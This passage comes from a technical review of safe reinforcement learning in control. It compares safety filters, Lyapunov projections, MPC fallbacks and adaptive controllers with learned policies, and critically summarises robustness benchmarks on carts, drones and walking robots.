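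Random disturbances also cause a problem because, even with an exact value function, the TD errors are zero only on average, and the radius shrinks whenever their running total is positive. In the consistency proof, negative totals offset positive ones, but a negative total has no benefit when the controller already applies the learned action in full. The claim of consistency 1 holds if every TD error is zero, as in a deterministic system with an exact value function. Under arbitrary disturbances, the value function would have to predict every disturbance to keep the errors at zero.

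### PROP with an MPC baseline

An appendix applies the theory to linear systems with an MPC baseline that predicts zero disturbance and has no state or input limits. If the system starts at zero and the radius never exceeds R̄, the state satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ C(W + bR̄)/(1 − ρ)

where b bounds the size of B. This generalises the cart's bound of 1.618(W + δ) and does not depend on the value function. The appendix also gives a formula for ROB, but it is extremely loose. For the cart it gives more than 130,000, compared with the actual 3.618.

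The experiments use the same kind of robot as the forecast tests, now following an unknown rose-shaped path. The learned policy comes from DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, and each component of the action can range from −100 to 100. With β = 0, PROP reduces to DDPG alone, which never converged because exploring such a wide range drove the robot into unstable states. With β = ∞, it reduces to the LQR baseline. Values of β between 5 and 25 gave the highest average reward over five random tests.

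In a second experiment, the disturbance averaged 0.5 in every state variable for 700 training episodes and −0.5 for the remaining 300. The reward was high before the change and recovered quickly afterwards with β = 10, and also with β = 1 when the action range was only −5 to 5. Li and colleagues presented these results as curves and did not tune β.

A nearly constant disturbance is also the easiest for a conventional controller to correct. The disturbance's standard deviation was only 0.05, and an input of ∓2.5 balances its average effect on the robot's velocity. LQR with integral action would have removed most of the offset, so the comparison with plain LQR overstates the benefit of learning.

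### Actions that satisfy a Lyapunov condition

Restricting the learned action to a ball around the baseline's action excludes large departures whether they help or harm. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, instead restrict the action's effect. They first design a robust LQR controller and a matrix P for which xᵀPx decreases under every permitted disturbance. At each state, they then find all actions that make xᵀPx decrease at a required rate α in the worst case, and project the network's output onto that set. The set is never empty because it contains the robust LQR action.

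The method works in continuous time and assumes that the disturbance is at most proportional to the size of the state and the input. For example, suppose a cart at position x has velocity u + w, where u is the control input and the disturbance w satisfies |w| ≤ 0.2|x|. If x² must decrease at a rate of at least αx², with α = 0.6, then u must be at most −0.5x when x is positive. At x = 1 metre, the method changes a learned action of 0.2 to −0.5 and leaves −0.7 unchanged.

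If the bound on the disturbance doesn't depend on the input, the set of permitted actions is a half-space (the region on one side of a plane) in any number of dimensions, and the projection is a single formula that takes very little computation. Otherwise, the projection requires an iterative solver. Both forms are differentiable, so the network can be trained through the projection, and every policy tried during training is already stable.

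Donti and colleagues compare the methods on five simulated systems. The table gives the average loss over 50 episodes, first under ordinary disturbances and then under disturbances an adversary chose to maximise each method's loss.

| System | Robust LQR | PPO | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance bound independent of input | 253 / 1009 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2321 |
| Synthetic, disturbance bound depends on input | 199 / 1900 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1669 |
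| Pole on a cart | 10.2 / 42.2 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected policy had a lower loss than robust LQR on all five systems under ordinary disturbances, and it never became unstable. A learned policy trained against an adversary, but without a projection, became unstable on both synthetic systems.

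Under adversarial disturbances, however, the projected policy's loss was more than twice that of robust LQR on the first system and nine times as high on the microgrid. The guarantee covers the decrease of xᵀPx but not the cost, so a policy can satisfy the condition with an unnecessarily large input. It then keeps the baseline's stability but may perform worse than the baseline in the worst case.

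The half-space can also admit inputs that are too large for a digital controller. In the example above, the input −50x satisfies the condition. But if the controller holds each input for 0.05 seconds, every step multiplies the distance by −1.5 and the cart diverges. A discrete-time condition would exclude this input by limiting the overshoot.

The guarantee also depends on where the disturbance bounds hold. For the pole and the quadrotor, the bounds cover the linearisation error only near the target, so Donti and colleagues chose starting states from which xᵀPx cannot rise enough for the state to leave that region. A steady wind violates the proportional bound because it does not vanish at the target. The paper has a separate H-infinity version for external disturbances.

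### Predictive safety filters

Neither a ball nor a decreasing xᵀPx represents a wall several steps ahead. The predictive safety filter, developed by Wabersich and Zeilinger, uses MPC for this purpose. At each step it looks for the input closest to the learned action π(x) from which a safe plan can continue:

minimise ‖u₀ − π(x)‖² over all plans that start with u₀, keep the limits and end in a terminal set

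If a safe plan can start with the learned action, the filter applies that action unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that allows a safe plan. Unlike the Simplex monitor, the filter does not need a recoverable region computed in advance, because solving its optimization problem tests whether the next state is recoverable.

The braking vehicle from the MPC analysis needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 4 metres per step. At 14 metres from the wall, the filter lets the policy keep its speed for one more step. At 10 metres, it allows only full braking. To avoid braking too early, the filter needs a horizon long enough for the vehicle to stop. A shorter horizon would still be safe, because every plan must end in the terminal set.

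With disturbances, the filter uses the tightened constraints of tube MPC, and recursive feasibility follows from the same shifted-plan argument. As with Simplex, the guarantee holds for any policy if the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

The filter does not guarantee good performance, because its objective measures only how much it changes the learned action. With the cart's limits from the tube MPC design, a policy that always pushes outwards would hold the cart at 0.9 metres on a windless day. Every action would be safe, but the cost would be far from zero.

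In *Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion* (Lelkó, Németh and colleagues, 2023), a supervisor also computes the final input by constrained optimisation. It combines an H-infinity controller with a PPO policy by solving a quadratic program to keep the vehicle's sideways error within limits. The paper demonstrates the design in simulation and on a small test vehicle.

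### Replacing online optimisation with stored safe actions

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) moves the optimisation into training. For each sampled state and disturbance, MPC computes a range of safe inputs, and the learning algorithm chooses an input from that range. The system stores the state, the chosen input and the resulting next state.

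During operation, the controller averages the stored inputs of nearby states, with more weight on the closest. A filter then bounds how far the next state can differ from a stored one. For each state variable i, the bound is

(1 + T Lᵢ) |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T L_u ‖u − ū‖

where x̄ and ū are a stored state and input, T is the time step, and Lᵢ and L_u measure how sensitive the dynamics are to the state and the input. The action passes if this bound is smaller than the distance from the stored next state to the edge of the safe set. Otherwise the controller applies a conservative default input or retrains on the current state.

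The bound assumes the same disturbance in both steps, but the actual disturbance may differ from the one in training. Suppose the cart must stay within 1 metre, and a stored step with no disturbance took it to 0.95 metres. If the cart returns to the same state and applies the same input, the bound is zero and the action passes. A disturbance that moves the cart a further 0.1 metres then takes it to 1.05, past the limit. The designer can fix this by adding a term for the difference in disturbances or by storing the next state under the worst disturbance.

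Even with this correction, the filter checks only the next state. That can be too late, as with the vehicle near the wall, unless the safe set contains only states from which the system can continue safely. The argument for the range of safe inputs also relies on the input affecting each state variable in a consistent direction, which may not hold in systems with several interacting inputs.

During operation, the controller still needs a model or an equivalent source of information about the dynamics, because at every step it estimates the sensitivities by evaluating the dynamics at slightly altered states and inputs. Kostelac and colleagues nevertheless describe it as independent of a model during operation. The controller saves computation because it no longer solves an optimisation problem.

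They test the method on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. The values are averages over 1,000 runs, except in the last row, which is based on median changes. Plunge is the wing's vertical movement.

| Measure | MPC | Learned policy alone | MPC-guided policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plunge | 8.0 mm | 8.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
| Time for plunge to settle | 2.47 s | 3.77 s | 2.02 s |
| Peak effective angle of attack | 2.28° | 2.18° | 1.73° |
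| Time for angle of attack to settle | 0.83 s | 2.73 s | 0.98 s |
| Typical change in flap command, share of maximum | 0.62% | 100% | 3.43% |

The combined method reduced the largest plunge by 14 per cent and the peak angle of attack by 24 per cent compared with MPC, and it moved the flap far more gently than the learned policy alone. Kostelac and colleagues do not report how many limit violations occurred or how often the filter rejected an action, so the experiment measures performance but does not test the safety guarantee.

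### Comparing the limits

The table shows how differently the restrictions work by listing the inputs that each one permits for the cart with a position limit of 1, an input limit of 0.5 and pushes of up to 0.1. The correction limit is 0.4, the largest value for which the LQR input alone stays within the motor's range. The Lyapunov column uses the discrete-time condition that the distance must not increase under any permitted push. The last column uses the tube MPC design from earlier.

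| Distance from mark | Correction of at most 0.4 | Lyapunov condition | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 to 0.40 | None | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.50 to 0.21 | −0.50 to −0.10 | −0.50 to 0.49 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 to −0.09 | −0.50 to −0.10 | −0.50 to 0.10 |

The predictive filter leaves the policy the most freedom and intervenes only near the limit. A bad policy can therefore keep the cart up to one metre from its mark, compared with 0.81 metres under the correction limit. The Lyapunov condition forces the cart back from any distance above 0.1 metres. Closer to the mark, a push can always increase the distance, so no input satisfies the condition and the designer has to suspend it.

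| Method | Guarantee | Information required | Main loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the correction | A state bound that grows with W + δ | The baseline's constants and W | The policy cannot cancel pushes larger than δ |
| PROP with TD errors | A cost close to the better controller's over a long task, under strong assumptions | A value function with bounded error | Errors in predicted cost can remove a good policy |
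| Lyapunov projection | Convergence at a set rate | P and a bound on the model uncertainty | The policy cannot let xᵀPx rise temporarily, even to lower the total cost |
| Predictive safety filter | State and input limits | A model, W, a terminal set and a fast solver | Few restrictions on a good policy, but no protection from a bad one within the limits |
| Lipschitz filter | The next state stays within the limits, if the bound covers the disturbance | Dense safe data and local sensitivities | The default input replaces the policy where data are sparse |

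A designer can combine a correction limit with a predictive filter to restrict both the size of the policy's mistakes and their consequences. At least one action must satisfy both restrictions. Using the same tube MPC controller as the centre of the ball and the source of the safe plans ensures this, because the controller's own input satisfies both.

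## Tests of learned policies against LQR and MPC under disturbance

In several direct tests, the learned policy withstood a larger push than LQR or MPC. The case for using LQR or MPC as a fallback assumes the opposite, that the model-based controller is more robust. A proven bound supports this assumption only for the disturbances it covers, and does not show that the controller will withstand a larger push than a learned policy.

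### What a fair test needs

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined earlier comparisons of drone controllers and found that many were biased toward the learned policy. Four of the papers they surveyed tested a learned policy against a geometric controller, a model-based design with feedback on position and orientation. In all four, the researchers optimised only the learned policy for the task's objective. Engineers also often tune the model-based controller's gains while the drone hovers and then test it on fast curves, or give only the learned policy the upcoming part of the path.

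Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same reward, the same training curves and the next ten points of the path. They then used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains. Each change improved the geometric controller's tracking.

A robustness test must also include disturbances that neither controller was designed for, preferably increased in steps to show where each one starts to fail. The flight tests in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use payloads of 0, 7.5, 15 and 25 per cent of the drone's mass, then an off-centre weight and a swinging load.

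The number of runs limits what a test can show about rare failures. If a controller completes 50 runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still almost 6 per cent. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent. Averages can also hide the cases that a fallback is meant to handle, so a test should report the worst results as well.

### Pushing a walking robot

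Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, simulated a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing 12 kilograms, walking straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. They compared a policy trained with PPO against an MPC that samples many action sequences, simulates each one and applies the start of the best. They increased the force of a push until part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground:

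| Direction of push | Limit for learned policy | Limit for MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backwards | 950 N | 330 N |
| To one side | 210 N | 290 N |
| To the other side | 250 N | 340 N |

Averaged over the four directions, the learned policy withstood 483 N and MPC 305 N. But if a push can come from anywhere, the weakest direction matters most, and there MPC withstood 260 N and the policy 210 N. Akki and Chen attribute the policy's sideways weakness to its heavy reliance on one joint in each leg, while MPC spreads the effort over three.

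The 950 N figure is doubtful. In a separate test, a backward push of only 150 N lasting 0.2 seconds brought the robot's body down almost to the point of failure under the learned policy. A 950 N push of the same duration would accelerate a free 12-kilogram body to nearly 16 metres per second, so the pushes in the limit test were probably shorter. Akki and Chen do not give their duration.

After a 150 N push, the learned policy recovered 0.25 seconds sooner than MPC if the push was forward and 0.33 seconds sooner if it was sideways, but 0.3 seconds later if it was backward. MPC could resume walking after a fall, while the learned policy struggled to. That ability is useful in a fallback, which may take over when the robot is already falling.

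The comparison did not measure MPC's tolerance of a wrong model, because MPC planned with the same physics engine that simulated the robot. Akki and Chen attribute part of the policy's advantage to its higher control rate. They do not report the number of runs, and they did not test MPC on the slippery and uneven ground where the policy slowed down.

In another simulation, reported in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a learned policy for a shape-changing drone also withstood large pushes, recovering very well from forces of up to about 1.25 to 1.5 times the drone's full thrust.

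### Drone tracking with equal tuning

Kunapuli and colleagues tuned learned and model-based controllers equally and found a much smaller gap between them than earlier papers had reported. In 1,000 simulated runs on curved paths, the average position error was 0.119 metres for the learned policy and 0.158 metres for the geometric controller. The policy corrected the initial error faster but kept a small offset, while the geometric controller's error converged to zero. The policy therefore has the advantage in short tests but loses it to the geometric controller in long ones.

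The difference in speed matters in some tasks. When a drone with a fixed arm had to catch a ball within 1.09 seconds, the learned policy always succeeded and the geometric controller succeeded 37 per cent of the time. With 1.99 seconds, both succeeded nearly every time.

The policy was much more sensitive to an error in the training model. The table gives the average position error on a simulated drone whose motors respond with a delay and have limited thrust:

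| Controller | Designed without motor effects | Designed with motor effects |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.856 m | 0.164 m |
| Geometric controller | 0.234 m | 0.183 m |

Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the policy trained without motor effects had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which the more realistic motors could not follow. The geometric controller has only a few gains and a fixed structure, which left less room for tuning to exploit the simplified motors. This result supports using a model-based fallback, although the policy trained on the better model was the most accurate of the four.

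### Drone racing and the choice of objective

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC. One followed a time-optimal trajectory computed in advance. The other, contouring control, maximised progress along a path while limiting its distance from that path. All three designs used a simple drone model, and the policy's training could also vary thrust and drag. Each simulated test had 50 starting positions. The table gives the share of successful flights:

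| Test | MPC on a fixed trajectory | Contouring MPC | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the simple model, thrust and drag varied | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Simulation with detailed aerodynamics | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The MPC on a fixed trajectory failed partly because a time-optimal trajectory leaves no spare thrust for corrections. In earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, a similar controller with a lower thrust limit completed every real flight. It took 6.12 seconds per lap, compared with 5.35 seconds for the learned policy. A fallback does not need to be the fastest controller, so the slower, more reliable design is the more relevant comparison.

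Song and colleagues then trained a policy on the same trajectory-following cost as MPC. MPC followed the trajectory more closely on average than this policy, with less variation, and both failed with the detailed aerodynamics. But a policy rewarded for progress through the gates passed them all, even when trained without varied conditions, because it flew closer to the centre of each gate. The advantage therefore came from the objective rather than a better optimiser. A designer can likewise make a fallback keep a margin from the limits instead of following the old reference exactly.

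*Race to Recovery* (2026) reviews later work on racing and drifting and concludes that reinforcement learning is now the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of a vehicle's handling. That conclusion is about performance and does not provide a worst-case bound.

### Wind and payload on real hardware

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors*, tested a learned policy and nonlinear MPC on a real three-kilogram drone with tilting rotors. Both ran 100 times per second on the same onboard computer.

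| Test | Measure | Learned policy | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan wind of 2.5 m/s | Average position error | 0.10 m | 0.04 m |
| Fan wind of 2.5 m/s | Standard deviation of position | 0.005 m | 0.028 m |
| Fan wind of 2.5 m/s | Average orientation error | 3.55° | 4.27° |
| Payload of 1 kg | Position error | About 0.2 m | About 0.4 m |
| Moving along a figure of eight | Average position error | 0.16 m | 0.05 m |

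In the wind, the policy held the drone steadier but farther from its target. The wind probably caused little of this offset, because the policy's error in a similar position without wind was 0.114 metres. The policy also recovered faster when the researchers pushed the drone with a stick.

The payload raised the drone's mass by 33 per cent, while training had varied it by only 10 per cent either way. The drone repeated each pair of poses three times with each load. MPC started with a smaller error than the learned policy, but its error grew about twice as fast with increasing load. Its model included the drone's body and tilting joints, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe a disturbance estimate. Since a payload acts as a constant force, offset-free MPC might have removed much of the error, so the test shows a weakness only of this particular MPC.

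In their simulation of 1,000 target poses, MPC had a smaller maximum position error than the policy, at 0.068 metres against 0.304. The maximum orientation errors were 171 degrees for MPC and 117 degrees for the policy, so both sometimes failed badly. MPC's average orientation error was also larger, at 25 degrees against 4, because some turns drove the rotor joints to their limits and left the drone unable to finish the rotation.

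### Randomised training and retuning

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many versions of the system that differ in quantities such as mass and friction. This is one reason a policy can tolerate changes that a controller designed for a single model handles badly. In tests by Haroon and colleagues, it made a CartPole policy much less sensitive to a change in mass.

The benefit of training with variation depends on the task. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust in a further 1,000 runs. The policy trained without variation had an average position error of 0.124 metres, and training with the same range of variation as the test reduced it only to 0.119 metres. The variation lowered the reward by 6 per cent for the policy trained without it and by 11 per cent for the geometric controller.

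A fixed policy also cannot cover an arbitrarily wide range. In the earlier system with A = 2 and an unknown input strength b, a linear gain K stabilises the system only if bK is between 1 and 3. If the largest possible b is three or more times the smallest, no single gain works for the whole range. A policy that also uses past measurements could estimate b and adjust.

Model-based controllers are easier to update than learned policies if the change is known. For one test, Zhang and colleagues removed the drone's battery and added a protective structure. They entered the new physical parameters into MPC but had to retrain the policy, and their standard training run took about 16 hours. Retuning MPC is not always easy, though. Song and colleagues report that an expert had to adjust contouring MPC by hand at the race track.

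### Results from safe-control-gym

Benchmark suites such as safe-control-gym provide standard simulated tasks that let researchers repeat each other's tests, but sharing a simulator does not by itself make a comparison fair.

Ghezzi and colleagues used it to compare MPC, a policy trained with PPO, and a combination in which the policy's predicted trajectory is the starting point for a single MPC solver iteration. They simulated a small drone following a figure of eight from three starting positions, without any added disturbance. The averages over the three runs are:

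| Controller | Tracking cost | Penalty for breaking limits |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.101 | 0 |
| MPC with one iteration, starting from its previous plan | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| MPC with one iteration, starting from the policy's trajectory | 0.122 | 0.020 |
| PPO policy alone | 0.196 | 0.153 |

The combination was much better than the policy alone. But MPC with one iteration did almost as well without the policy, so most of the improvement came from MPC. This time MPC also had more information than the policy, because it received the next 40 points of the path while the policy received one.

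Dimanidis, Ok and Esfahani (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, added an unknown, oscillating force to a simpler drone task in the same suite. An MPC that used a linear model without the force had a lower cost than a PPO policy trained for three million steps. The comparison covered 20 starting positions and MPC horizons of 15 steps or more. It measured cost only over the last 40 per cent of each run, which excludes the initial recovery, where learned policies did better in other tests.

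### Adding L1 adaptive control to a policy

Some methods compensate for disturbances during operation instead of replacing the learned policy. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies With L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a controller that tries to make the disturbed system behave like the one on which the policy was trained.

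The L1 controller uses a model of the training system to predict the next state. From the prediction error x̃, it estimates the total disturbance as

σ̂ = −a x̃ / (e^(aT) − 1)

where T is the time between estimates and a is a positive constant. When T is short, this is close to −x̃/T, the rate at which the actual state is departing from the prediction. The controller smooths the estimate with a low-pass filter and subtracts it from the policy's action.

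It can cancel only matched disturbances, which act in the same way as a control input. A weaker motor causes a matched disturbance, but a side wind on an ordinary drone causes an unmatched one, because the drone must tilt before it can push sideways.

The method also cannot correct a bad policy. With the faulty cart policy from earlier, the cart moves exactly as the model predicts, so the estimated disturbance is zero and the cart still runs away.

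Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a real Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the first joint. The task was to swing both links upright and balance them. They weakened the motor's input, added weights and attached a rubber band, in various combinations. With L1 control, a policy trained with the PILCO algorithm succeeded under every condition, and one trained with SAC failed only under the most extreme. Without L1 control, a SAC policy trained with domain randomisation also failed only under that condition, and it succeeded there when L1 control was added. They report success or failure for each condition, not a success rate over repeated runs.

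Domain randomisation and L1 control can complement each other, but they can also interact badly. The randomised policy already reacted strongly to errors, and in one test Cheng and colleagues had to slow the L1 filter to prevent large vibrations.

The drone results come only from simulation, with ten cases for each type of disturbance. The policy was computed by trajectory optimisation on a known model. L1 control kept the drone close to its ideal path when its propellers lost up to half their effectiveness or its mass increased two- to fivefold. It helped less in wind, which was largely unmatched, meaning that the control inputs could not directly cancel most of its effect.

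### Learning from an MPC expert with hindsight

Dimanidis and colleagues repair the training data instead. Their method uses an approximate model to work out past disturbances from recorded states and inputs. An MPC expert then computes the best input at each step, given the disturbances that followed. Like the clairvoyant controller, this expert is non-causal, meaning that it needs future disturbances, so the method trains a policy to imitate it using only the current state and recent disturbances. Where no limit is active, the policy is linear in those quantities. The training problem is convex, so the solver can find the best fit to the data.

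In the drone task with the oscillating force, a policy that used the last two disturbances nearly matched an MPC that knew the force in advance. This disturbance is unusually easy to predict, because every future value of a sine wave of known frequency is a fixed linear combination of its last two values. CQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data, needed about ten times as many samples to reach similar performance.

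Such a policy can do worse than LQR when the pattern of disturbance changes. Suppose the recorded pushes on the cart reverse at every step, and the policy sees only the last one. The expert's correction is then +0.447 times the last push, because the next push will be in the opposite direction. In a steady wind, the same correction pushes the cart with the wind. The cart settles 2.34w from its mark, and the cost per step is 6.48w², compared with 3.62w² for LQR.

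To reduce this risk, Dimanidis and colleagues also use a robust expert, which plans for the worst disturbance sequence within a chosen distance of the recorded one. A moderate distance lowered the cost in their simulations, probably in part because it also allowed for errors in the linear model. The method is still less reliable if the disturbance depends on the state or input, because a different action would then have produced a different disturbance. Their results on simulated walking and hopping robots, for which an adequate model is hard to build, do not test this part of the method because they leave out the MPC expert.

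### Testing the two controllers together

Most of these comparisons test each controller separately, which is not enough to predict how well a fallback will protect a policy. On Song and colleagues' real drone, the learned policy succeeded in 85 per cent of flights and contouring MPC in 50 per cent. If a monitor could choose the right controller before each flight, the combined success rate could be anywhere from 85 to 100 per cent, depending on how often MPC succeeds where the policy fails.

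A handover during a flight is harder, because the fallback starts from whatever state the policy has left the system in. In Akki and Chen's test, the robot was already walking steadily under MPC when it was pushed, while a fallback might take over with the robot tilted and one foot off the ground. A direct test would disturb the system under the learned policy, let the monitor switch to the fallback, and record how often the fallback recovers. Jäger and colleagues' tests with reversed steering come close, since a real robot had to recover from the policy's mistakes, but those mistakes came from a fault in the policy's output, not from an external disturbance.

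A continuous combination is simpler to test. The controller in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional feedback law in simulated turbulence. Setting the correction to zero leaves only the feedback law, so any difference in tracking comes from the correction. In the L1 experiments, Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on hardware by testing each policy with and without the added controller.
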